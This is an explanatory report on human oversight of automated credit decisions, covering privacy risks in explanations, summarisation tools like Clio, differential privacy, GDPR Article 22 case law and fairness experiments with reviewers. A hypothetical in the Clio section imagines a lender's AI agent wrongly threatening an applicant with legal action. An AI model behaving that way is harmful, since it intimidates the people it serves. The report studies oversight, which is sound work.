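An explanation can also expose the applicant it concerns, even if that person is not in the training data. The feature attribution for the €8,000 loan depended on the applicant's debts, income and time in the job, so someone who obtained it might be able to estimate those figures. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof that, for one simple kind of model, the original data can be recovered without error from exact SHAP values. Real services usually return approximate values, which make recovery less certain.

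In other research, explanations revealed sensitive attributes such as race or sex better than predictions alone did. They could do so even when the model never received the attribute, because other facts, such as a postcode, can be related to it. Removing a sensitive column from the data therefore doesn't ensure that explanations won't reveal it.

The lender should treat an explanation report as carefully as the loan file. Oksuz and colleagues recommend checking the identity of anyone who opens a stored report, encrypting reports, limiting how long an organisation keeps them and recording who reads them. Limiting how many explanations a person can request would help against someone who queries the system repeatedly, but not against someone who steals a report.

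Developers can also add random noise or remove detail. Oksuz and colleagues report in *DeepLeak* (2026) that such measures reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. But noise creates a problem for overseers. Cresswell points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (2025) that a randomised explanation can differ each time someone requests it for the same case. A loan reviewer who requests an explanation twice might see debts listed as the main factor the first time and time in the job the second.

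Adding noise while training the model protects the privacy of the people in its training data, but not that of a new applicant who receives an explanation. It can also make explanations less faithful and widen gaps in accuracy between well-represented and under-represented groups. Cresswell gives the example of a fictional bank where specialists oversee each quality, but no one checks how a change to improve one affects the others. The compliance team approves a credit card model as unbiased, and the privacy team then has the developers retrain it with noise. Nobody repeats the bias test, and the new version disadvantages women.

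### Redaction and tiered access

Redaction means removing identifying details before an overseer sees a record. The lender's reviewers rarely need an applicant's phone number or full account number, but they may need the name to check that the payslip belongs to the applicant.

A file may identify someone even without a name. If it describes the only vet in a small town, local staff will know who it is. Tamkin and colleagues therefore define private information broadly, to include details that identify a small organisation or a village of 100 people. A redaction tool that followed this definition would remove the vet's occupation and town, but a reviewer might need both to judge whether the income was plausible.

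Under tiered access, overseers start with limited information and open more when they have a reason. A reviewer might first see the main figures and the system's output, then open the bank statements if something looks wrong, and the software would record the reason. This works when the first screen contains a clue, but the typing error about the employer's letter would have looked normal until somebody opened the letter.

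The extra step also discourages checking. A reviewer paid per file has little reason to write a justification for opening a bank statement when approving the system's decision takes one click. The lender could reduce this problem by automatically giving reviewers access to all documents for a random sample of files and for those where the system's confidence is lowest.

### Automated summaries of conversations

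Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is a tool for studying how people use Claude without reading their conversations. It works in four main steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
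4. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in Clio's final groups. In a separate test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Summaries can reveal problems that nobody would notice in single conversations. Clio found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.

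To do this, Anthropic had to give up some of Clio's privacy protection. For safety work, it runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and staff can trace results to individual accounts. It limits access to a small number of people instead. Overseers can measure how often a problem occurs using anonymous groups, but they need to identify the people responsible in order to stop them.

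Clio is also poor at finding rare failures, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. If the lender used a similar tool on messages between applicants and its agent, it might discover that the agent kept asking hundreds of people for the same payslip, but it would probably miss a single applicant whom the agent had wrongly threatened with legal action.

The people who use the summaries depend on the model that wrote them. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each without being able to read them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that this made errors in the categories hard to catch. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats they could read, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to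 the Claude conversations.

A badly worded question can also lead Claude to report problems that don't exist. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name something even when nothing did, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which recommends including an option for "nothing notable". A lender that relied on such summaries would still need someone with permission to read a few of the original messages.

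Clio's protections have no mathematical guarantee because its output is free text. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and showed that all its layers of protection can fail together and expose a person's medical history.

Anthropic later gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results. They could not identify anyone, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, one who works only from published results. Anthropic thinks a more active attack is possible but far too difficult for what the attacker would gain.

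Leaving out small groups doesn't always hide them. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. A lender could make the same mistake by publishing that it had refused 120 people in a town, 119 of whom were not farmers. Anyone who knew that the town's only farmer had applied would learn that the farmer was refused.

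### Adding noise to published totals

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to results. It guarantees that including or removing any one person's record makes only a limited difference to the probability of each possible result:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

In differential privacy, a smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives people stronger protection. With ε at 0.5, one person's record can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

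Suppose the lender wants to publish how many wrong decisions an audit found in each group of applicants, and the size of each group is already public. One person can change a group's count by at most 1, so the lender can meet the guarantee by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is 2 here. This distribution is symmetrical, with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 cases, however large the group is.

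| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 4,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 6 | 600 |
| True error rate | 15% | 15% |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 7 percentage points | 0.07 points |
| Range that contains 95% of published rates | About 0% to 30% | 14.85% to 15.15% |

The noise makes almost no difference to the large group but can hide the problem in the small one. If the system's usual error rate is 5%, a group of 40 should have about two errors a month. Six or more would occur by chance in about 1.4% of months, so an analyst who saw the exact count would have good reason to investigate. With the noise, an ordinary group would show six or more in about 9% of months. If the lender monitored 100 such groups, it would get about nine false alarms a month instead of one or two.

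Publishing more tables makes this worse. If the lender broke the errors down by region, age and type of job, each applicant would appear in three tables. To keep the total ε at 0.5, the lender could give each table a third of that total, and the standard deviation for a group of 40 would rise to 21 percentage points.

Combining months reduces the effect of the noise. After a year at the same rate, the small group would have 480 applicants and 72 wrong decisions, and the noise in a single annual figure would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But applicants in that group might receive wrong decisions for a year before the figures showed it.

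The lender can give its own analyst exact counts under strict access rules and add noise only to the figures it publishes. The analyst could then investigate the six errors in the first month, while outsiders would have to trust the lender's account of what happened in its smallest groups.

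## Human review as a data protection right, and the privacy of reviewers

When a lender's staff read an applicant's bank statements, the applicant loses some privacy. EU data protection law nevertheless treats human review as a protection for applicants, because Article 22 of the GDPR limits the important decisions a computer may make about people on its own. The lender therefore has to know whether its reviewers do enough for the decisions to count as human ones. To prove that they do, the lender may want to record how the reviewers work, but the reviewers have privacy rights too.

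### Decisions that a computer makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions under which such decisions are legal: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review can therefore happen before a decision, which keeps the decision outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard for someone who objects.

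The rule would be easy to evade if any employee's click counted as review. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), reports that EU regulators' guidelines rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require more than "a token gesture". The test, usually called meaningful human involvement, is whether a person took a real part in the decision.

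According to the draft, reviewers should consider everything relevant to the decision, including facts the system does not have. For example, a system might treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see that somebody had misplaced a comma. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the authorities are keeping the address secret to protect the person. If reviewers are not free to consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated.

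The draft also acknowledges that reviewers have their own biases and that asking someone for more information can burden them. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* explains that the change would turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could decide by automated means alone even if a person could have made the same decision. This would help a lender that relied on the contract exception, because it would no longer have to worry that having human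 reviewers available made automation unnecessary.

*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise between national governments appeared to drop the change. In August 2026, PPC Land still described the Commission's text as a proposal.

### When a score is already the decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

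The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection, because the agency could claim it decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

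The ruling did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. A bank that refused half of its low-scoring applicants after reading their files would be relying less on the score.

The ruling also complicates human review, because an applicant who wants a person to reconsider everything may need to approach both the agency and the bank. The agency's staff can check the data behind a score, but only the bank's staff have the applicant's new employment contract, and they cannot recalculate the score.

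Courts and regulators have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores two months later. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

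### What the applicant can find out

People can contest a decision effectively only if they know how the organisation reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as insufficient. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form that let her understand which of her data had affected the result and how.

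The Court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, the lender could tell the applicant that they would have received the €8,000 loan with €4,000 less debt. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not use it. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

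The applicant may still need to know which data the lender used. If the system recorded six months in the job instead of six years, a statement about debt alone would not help the applicant find the mistake. According to Hogan Lovells's summary, the Dutch authority's 2026 draft guidance says explanations should let people check the accuracy of their data and use their rights to human intervention and to challenge decisions.

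These rights to an explanation may not apply if a person took part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act will be broader in this respect, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated.

### Did Uber's staff really decide?

The ride-hailing company Uber has spent years defending how it deactivated drivers' accounts. In one case, drivers lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud. Uber replied that software had only flagged possible fraud, and that a team of specialists had investigated each driver. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account.

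An Amsterdam court accepted in 2021 that Uber's review process involved meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court relied on Uber's own description of that process. The drivers therefore lost their protection against solely automated decisions and, as EU Law Analysis (2021) explains, their claim to information about the algorithm.

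The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for evidence of what the staff had done and found in April 2023 that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted between a warning and a final decision.

The court ruled that Uber had deactivated three of the four drivers by automated means alone. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. An interview is better evidence of human involvement than a written procedure, but it does not prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome.

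The ruling also means that a company cannot justify an automatic decision about one driver by showing that it carefully considered another driver's case.

Uber's defence that an explanation would reveal trade secrets failed too. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*, 2023).

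A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The drivers had complained to the French regulator, CNIL, whose *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud and blocked others, temporarily or permanently, because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both kinds of blocking.

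PPC Land reports that the fine covered conduct from 2018 to 2022 and Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has appealed. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and maintains that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

Despite its size, the fine gives the lender little guidance on how much review is enough, because the regulator found that nobody had reviewed these decisions. The 2023 appeal is more useful because the company in that case had reviewers and still lost.

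In a collective action, the Dutch foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaks Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and choosing who is offered each ride. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites economists hired by the foundation, who estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour. No court has ruled on these allegations in this case.

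A person could review a decision to close an account, but could hardly review every fare in the time a passenger is willing to wait. If a court decided that these small decisions together had a significant effect on drivers, Uber would need either an exception to Article 22 or a different way to set pay.

### The UK test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts meaningful human involvement into legislation by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as how likely they are to default on a loan.

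Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK lender can generally make solely automated decisions if it tells applicants about the decisions and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. It does not need one of the three EU exceptions unless it uses specially protected data, such as health records, which is subject to stricter rules.

In a report published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time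 they have.

The committee's standard is demanding, given that reviewers in experiments often followed wrong suggestions because of automation bias. The committee's recommendations, which include a new AI bill, change the law only if Parliament adopts them.

### Twenty seconds per file

Suppose one of the lender's reviewers spends 20 seconds on each file and follows the score 99% of the time. At 240 words a minute, the reviewer could read about 80 words in that time, which is not enough to compare an application form with a payslip and three months of bank statements. Under EU law, the lender would probably struggle to show that the reviewer took a real part in most of the decisions. The result would probably be the same under the UK test, because the decisions depend almost entirely on profiling.

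Twenty seconds could still be enough for some files. If the lender is not allowed to lend to anyone under 18, a reviewer can quickly confirm an applicant's date of birth. The EDPS similarly notes that checking that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

The figure might also be an average. A reviewer who spent 10 seconds each on 95% of the files and three and a half minutes on each of the rest would average 20 seconds per file. The applicants in the smaller group might have received meaningful review, but this would not help the others, just as Uber's interview with one driver did not help the other three.

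The agreement rate is harder to interpret. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. It says this rate raises questions about whether officers exercised independent judgment, but may also reflect trust in the tool. The rate alone cannot settle the question. The lender's system, for example, gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, so even a reviewer who found every error would agree with it 95% of the time.

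| Reviewer | Agreement with the system | Errors corrected | Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 95% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Performs like the lender's earlier reviewers | About 95% | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Reverses one decision in 20 at random | 95% | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Reverses one in 100, always correctly | 99% | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Reverses one in 100 at random | 99% | 5 | 95 | 590 |

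The first three reviewers agree with the system equally often, but one is perfect and another chooses at random. The 99% rate is still informative, because a reviewer who reverses only 100 decisions can't correct more than 100 of the 500 errors. The lender can draw this conclusion only if it knows roughly how many errors the system makes. If the system made just 5 errors, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99.95% of the time, and a reviewer who agreed 99% of the time would be reversing too many decisions.

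An overall rate also does not show the direction of the reversals. Suppose the system proposes 2,000 refusals. If all 100 reversals turn refusals into approvals, the reviewer follows 95% of the proposed refusals. If they all turn approvals into refusals, the reviewer never approves an applicant whom the system would have refused.

Accuracy also differs from meaningful involvement. One reviewer might read every document, think carefully and agree with the score because the file supports it. Another might reverse decisions out of dislike for certain applicants. Disagreeing with the score more often does not make the second reviewer a better safeguard.

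To decide whether human review was real, a court or regulator would need to know what reviewers could see, how long they had, whether they could change the result and what they did in the particular case. Formal authority to change the result is not enough. The EDPS describes Polish job centres where staff could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into groups, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

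The lender could accept that its decisions are automated and offer proper review to people who object, instead of defending its 20-second reviews. Reviewing all 10,000 files for 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours a month. If 5% of the 2,000 refused applicants objected, spending half an hour on each case would take 50 hours. In the EU, the lender would need to meet one of the exceptions that allow solely automated decisions, and its reviewers would need the power to reverse a refusal.

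This would be a better use of staff time than glancing at every file, but it would help only people who complained. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. The lender should therefore tell applicants about the right in the refusal message, and still check a sample of unchallenged refusals.

### Monitoring the reviewers

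A lender that expects to defend its reviews in court has a reason to record as much as possible about them. Its software could measure the time each reviewer spends on a file, log every click and use a camera to track where they look, though none of this directly shows whether the reviewer thought about the case.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses or encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Time per file | Whether the reviewer had time to read the documents | The reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else |
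| Documents opened | Whether the payslip appeared on the screen | The reviewer may not have compared it with the form |
| Decisions reversed | Whether the reviewer ever disagrees | A target may encourage needless reversals |
| Gaze | Which part of the screen the reviewer looked at | The reviewer may look at a figure without understanding it |

Targets can make review worse. If the lender's reviewer chose decisions at random, telling them to reverse 5% instead of 1% would raise the number of wrong decisions from 590 to 950. Pressure for speed can lead reviewers to skip proper checks. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically claimed money back from welfare recipients, performance targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review, according to the EDPS.

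The GDPR's limits on collecting personal data protect reviewers as well as applicants. The lender also needs a legal basis for monitoring reviewers and must tell them about it. It usually can't rely on their consent, because employees may feel unable to refuse their employer. If the monitoring is likely to put reviewers' rights at high risk, the lender must assess its impact before it begins.

National employment law can set further limits. In Germany, for example, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say when the company introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

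In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's private messages on an account he had opened for work, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because its courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method.

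By these standards, the lender could probably justify recording who opened an applicant's file and who made the decision, since it also needs those records for security. Timing every action would be harder to justify, and continuous gaze tracking would be harder still if the lender could test its reviewers in another way.

The AI Act adds rules for monitoring tools that use AI. It bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the lender could not use a camera to detect whether reviewers looked bored. The Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates employees' performance as high-risk. From December 2027, a lender that used such a tool on its reviewers would have to assign people to oversee it.

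Reviewers can rely on Article 22 as well. If software automatically suspended reviewers who approved files too quickly, the lender would be treating them much as Uber treated its drivers. A manager would have to consider the reviewer's explanation, for example that the lender had given them a batch of unusually simple files.

### Evidence that is less intrusive

Seeded test cases are invented files, each with a known problem, that the lender mixes in with real ones. Airports use the same idea in Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. The software occasionally adds a fictional threat to an X-ray image of a bag and immediately shows the screener whether they found it.

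To test its reviewers, the lender could create 100 fictional files a month, each with a problem such as an income on the form that contradicts the payslip. These files expose no applicant's data, and the lender needs to record only whether the reviewer noticed the problem. It should tell reviewers that the tests exist, but not which files they are.

Suppose ten reviewers each receive ten test files, and the team finds 40 of the 100 problems. The team's true detection rate is then probably between 30% and 50%. A reviewer who finds four out of ten could plausibly have a true rate from 12% to 74%. The lender would learn something useful about the team but very little about each reviewer, so it would lose little by storing the results without names. The software could still give each reviewer private feedback.

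The lender can answer other questions with team-level statistics. It could calculate the typical time per file, how often reviewers opened the payslip and how many proposed refusals they reversed, then delete the individual timings. If the team spent less than 30 seconds on most files, its workload would be the likely cause, and managers could change that without knowing who was fastest. But if the group is very small, these figures can reveal an individual's results, as the lender's published totals can.

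Neither method proves that a reviewer properly considered a particular applicant's file. To show this, the reviewer could write a short note stating which documents they checked and why they agreed or disagreed with the score. A note such as "Payslip confirms income, but the debt listed was repaid in March" would be much better evidence than a recording of the reviewer's eye movements, and would also help the lender explain the decision to the applicant. The Court of Appeal had no comparable evidence for the three Uber drivers.

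Writing notes takes time, and busy reviewers may start pasting the same sentence into every file. A supervisor could catch this by comparing a random sample of notes with the documents, without recording anyone's screen all day. The lender could reserve detailed individual logs for specific suspicions, such as evidence that a reviewer was selling approvals, and tell staff in advance who could open the logs and when.

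## Oversight and fairness between groups

A reviewer's note can show that one applicant received proper attention, but not whether the lender treats women as well as men, or immigrants as well as people born in the country. Lawmakers expect human oversight to help with unequal treatment of groups too. Article 14 of the AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. *Better together*, an article on the Act, argues that oversight is meant partly to protect that right by addressing AI bias.

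For human oversight to make a system fairer, overseers must notice when it treats a group unfairly and then correct this without adding unfairness of their own. They can fail at either step.

### What one reviewer can see

Suppose the lender's system approves 50% of business loan applications from group A and 42% from group B. A reviewer handles 25 applications from each group in a day. On average, the system will have approved about two more in group A than in group B, but the numbers vary by chance from day to day. The standard error measures how far an approval rate typically strays from its long-run value:

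standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the approval rate and *n* is the number of applications. With a rate of 50% and 25 applications, the standard error is 10 percentage points, which is more than the 8-point gap the reviewer would need to notice. On about one day in four, the reviewer would see more approvals in group B than in group A.

| Applications from each group | Standard error of one approval rate | Standard error of the gap | Could someone detect an 8-point gap? |
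|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 14 points | No |
| 310 | 2.8 points | 4 points | Barely |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | Yes |

The reviewer would need more than 12 days of results to reach 310 applications from each group. Nobody tracks that many results from memory, but the lender's software could easily count approvals across all its reviewers. Finding unfairness between groups is therefore mainly a job for system-level monitoring. Even an analyst will struggle to detect unfairness when groups are small, especially if the only available figures have noise added to protect privacy.

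Reviewers can still catch some unfairness in individual files, such as different results for two nearly identical applications, and report it to the analyst.

### Which gaps are unfair

A gap in loan approval rates between groups does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debts. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several definitions of fairness that an analyst could use. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, while equal opportunity requires them only among people who would repay.

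The lender's system could satisfy one definition and violate the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 600 in group A and 500 in group B would repay. The system approves 450 of the 600 and 375 of the 500, which is 75% in both cases, so it satisfies equal opportunity. It also approves 50 people in group A and 45 in group B who would default. The overall approval rates are then 50% and 42%, so the system violates demographic parity.

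The lender can calculate approval rates from its own records, but it can't calculate equal opportunity directly because it rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An analyst may therefore monitor demographic parity instead, even if equal opportunity is the better standard for loans.

Teodorescu and colleagues criticise the AI Act for telling providers to avoid discrimination without specifying how to measure it. A provider might choose one definition of discrimination and certify that its system complies. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the deployer's overseer would not be bound by that choice and would have to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has so far relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. Overseers can therefore object to a system that passes its provider's tests, but they have no clear threshold for doing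 so.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre conducted the most direct test of whether overseers prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to serve as applicants whose real performance they would know. These participants added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would do well. The "generic" system used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" system did not receive gender or nationality.

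Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either to hire one for the adding task or to lend one money. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone, some received advice from the fair system and some from the generic system. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic, including gender, affected an applicant's grade. The experiment therefore tested what overseers do when they can see that a system is unfair.

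The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic system and the fair one, and they rated both as equally fair. Effective overseers would have resisted the generic system more. The professionals did not follow either system very closely, and even when one gave an applicant an overall grade two steps higher than the other applicant's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time.

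Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not German participants' bias against Italians, even though the system ignored nationality. The generic system made participants less likely to choose Italians.

Its effect on gender discrimination is less certain. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), concludes that the generic system turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The full report is more cautious, finding that gender grades only marginally influenced choices and that the reversal was most pronounced among male participants.

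Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians were also more likely to choose them, and this effect was about as strong with either system as without AI. The fair system therefore did not stop people from acting on their preferences, but it also did not help them discriminate more precisely, as some researchers had feared it would.

The reward for following the advice also differed between the two systems. The table shows the average performance of the applicants participants chose and of those the systems recommended.

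| | No AI | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid per 100 units lent, participants' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid per 100 units lent, system's choices | | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed, participants' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed, system's choices | | 61.2 | 64.8 |

A bank that cared only about repayment would have preferred the generic system. The comparison may overstate how well both systems perform, because the team did not test them on a separate group of applicants. But it illustrates a problem for overseers, since an employer may profit from using a characteristic that the law forbids.

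The experiment has other limits. Participants saw only six facts about each applicant and had no documents to check, so they had little basis for improving on the advice. Those who worked without AI did no better than chance. Because participants mostly ignored the systems, the results are weak evidence about workplaces where staff accept almost every recommendation. In a separate study that *BiasLab* (2026) cites, people who received advice from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose from each group at equal rates.

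### Whose interests overseers serve

The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of the participants about how they had reasoned. Many thought their job was to represent their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy.

The interviewees were 13 volunteers, so the study cannot show how common such views are. But the interviews suggest that the professionals sometimes recognised unfairness and did not think it was their role to correct it, a problem that more information about the system would not solve. Sterz and colleagues would say that such overseers lack fitting intentions, because they are not trying to reduce the risk to applicants.

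Most interviewees also did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The lender could give its reviewers a written rule against accepting refusals based on an applicant's nationality, even if nationality helps to predict repayment. Reviewers could then object without deciding for themselves whether fairness mattered more than profit.

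Other overseers want to act but lack the power. The EDPS describes how England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds were affected most. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### Recruiters who made an AI's list fairer

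Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through this list and then search the database for more people, or skip the list and only search.

Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure, and a ratio of 0.8 means that if recruiters contacted 10% of the men, they contacted 8% of the women.

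| How Jobindex found the candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who examined the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters' selections from the AI's list had a smaller gap between women and men than the AI's own top recommendations. The people the recruiters found afterwards narrowed the gap further, but human involvement did not close it.

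The comparison between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it is weaker evidence, because Jobindex did not assign vacancies at random. Recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on the industry and how hard the search was. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters examined the list, slightly above the 0.699 for all vacancies. This suggests that some of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 came from the vacancies themselves.

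The ratios also compare contacted candidates with everyone who had a CV online, whether or not they were qualified for the job. If most vacancies were in fields where men outnumber women, the ratio could be below 1 without any discrimination. Kaya and Bogers therefore looked at each job category separately and found that recruiters still contacted men disproportionately in 85% of the 87 categories. These included childcare, where women had 63.7% of the CVs.

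One possible reason people helped at Jobindex but not in the Joint Research Centre's experiment is that Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender in its search results, so recruiters could not easily act on a preference for men or women. The professionals in the experiment saw each applicant's gender and nationality. Another possible reason is that Jobindex's recruiters could search for other people, whereas the professionals had to choose one of two applicants. Neither study tested these explanations.

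### Unfairness that reviewers add

Even if the lender's system treated everyone equally, its reviewers could introduce a gap. Suppose the system approves 800 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. If reviewers then reverse more approvals in group B and more refusals in group A, group A ends up with a higher approval rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the system | 800 | 800 |
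| Approvals that reviewers reverse | 16 | 48 |
| Refusals that reviewers reverse | 20 | 10 |
| Approved after review | 804 | 762 |

An analyst who tested only the AI system would find no difference between the groups, although human review had created a gap of 4.2 percentage points in final approval rates. The lender therefore needs to monitor its final decisions too. The analyst should also compare reversals between the groups, since reviewers overturned three times as many approvals in group B. This difference is less likely to be due to chance than the gap in approval rates, and it shows where that gap arose.

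The analyst would still have to check whether the reversals were justified. Perhaps more applicants in group B had submitted payslips that contradicted their forms. Rechecking a random sample of the reversed files, with the group hidden from the rechecker, would help answer this.

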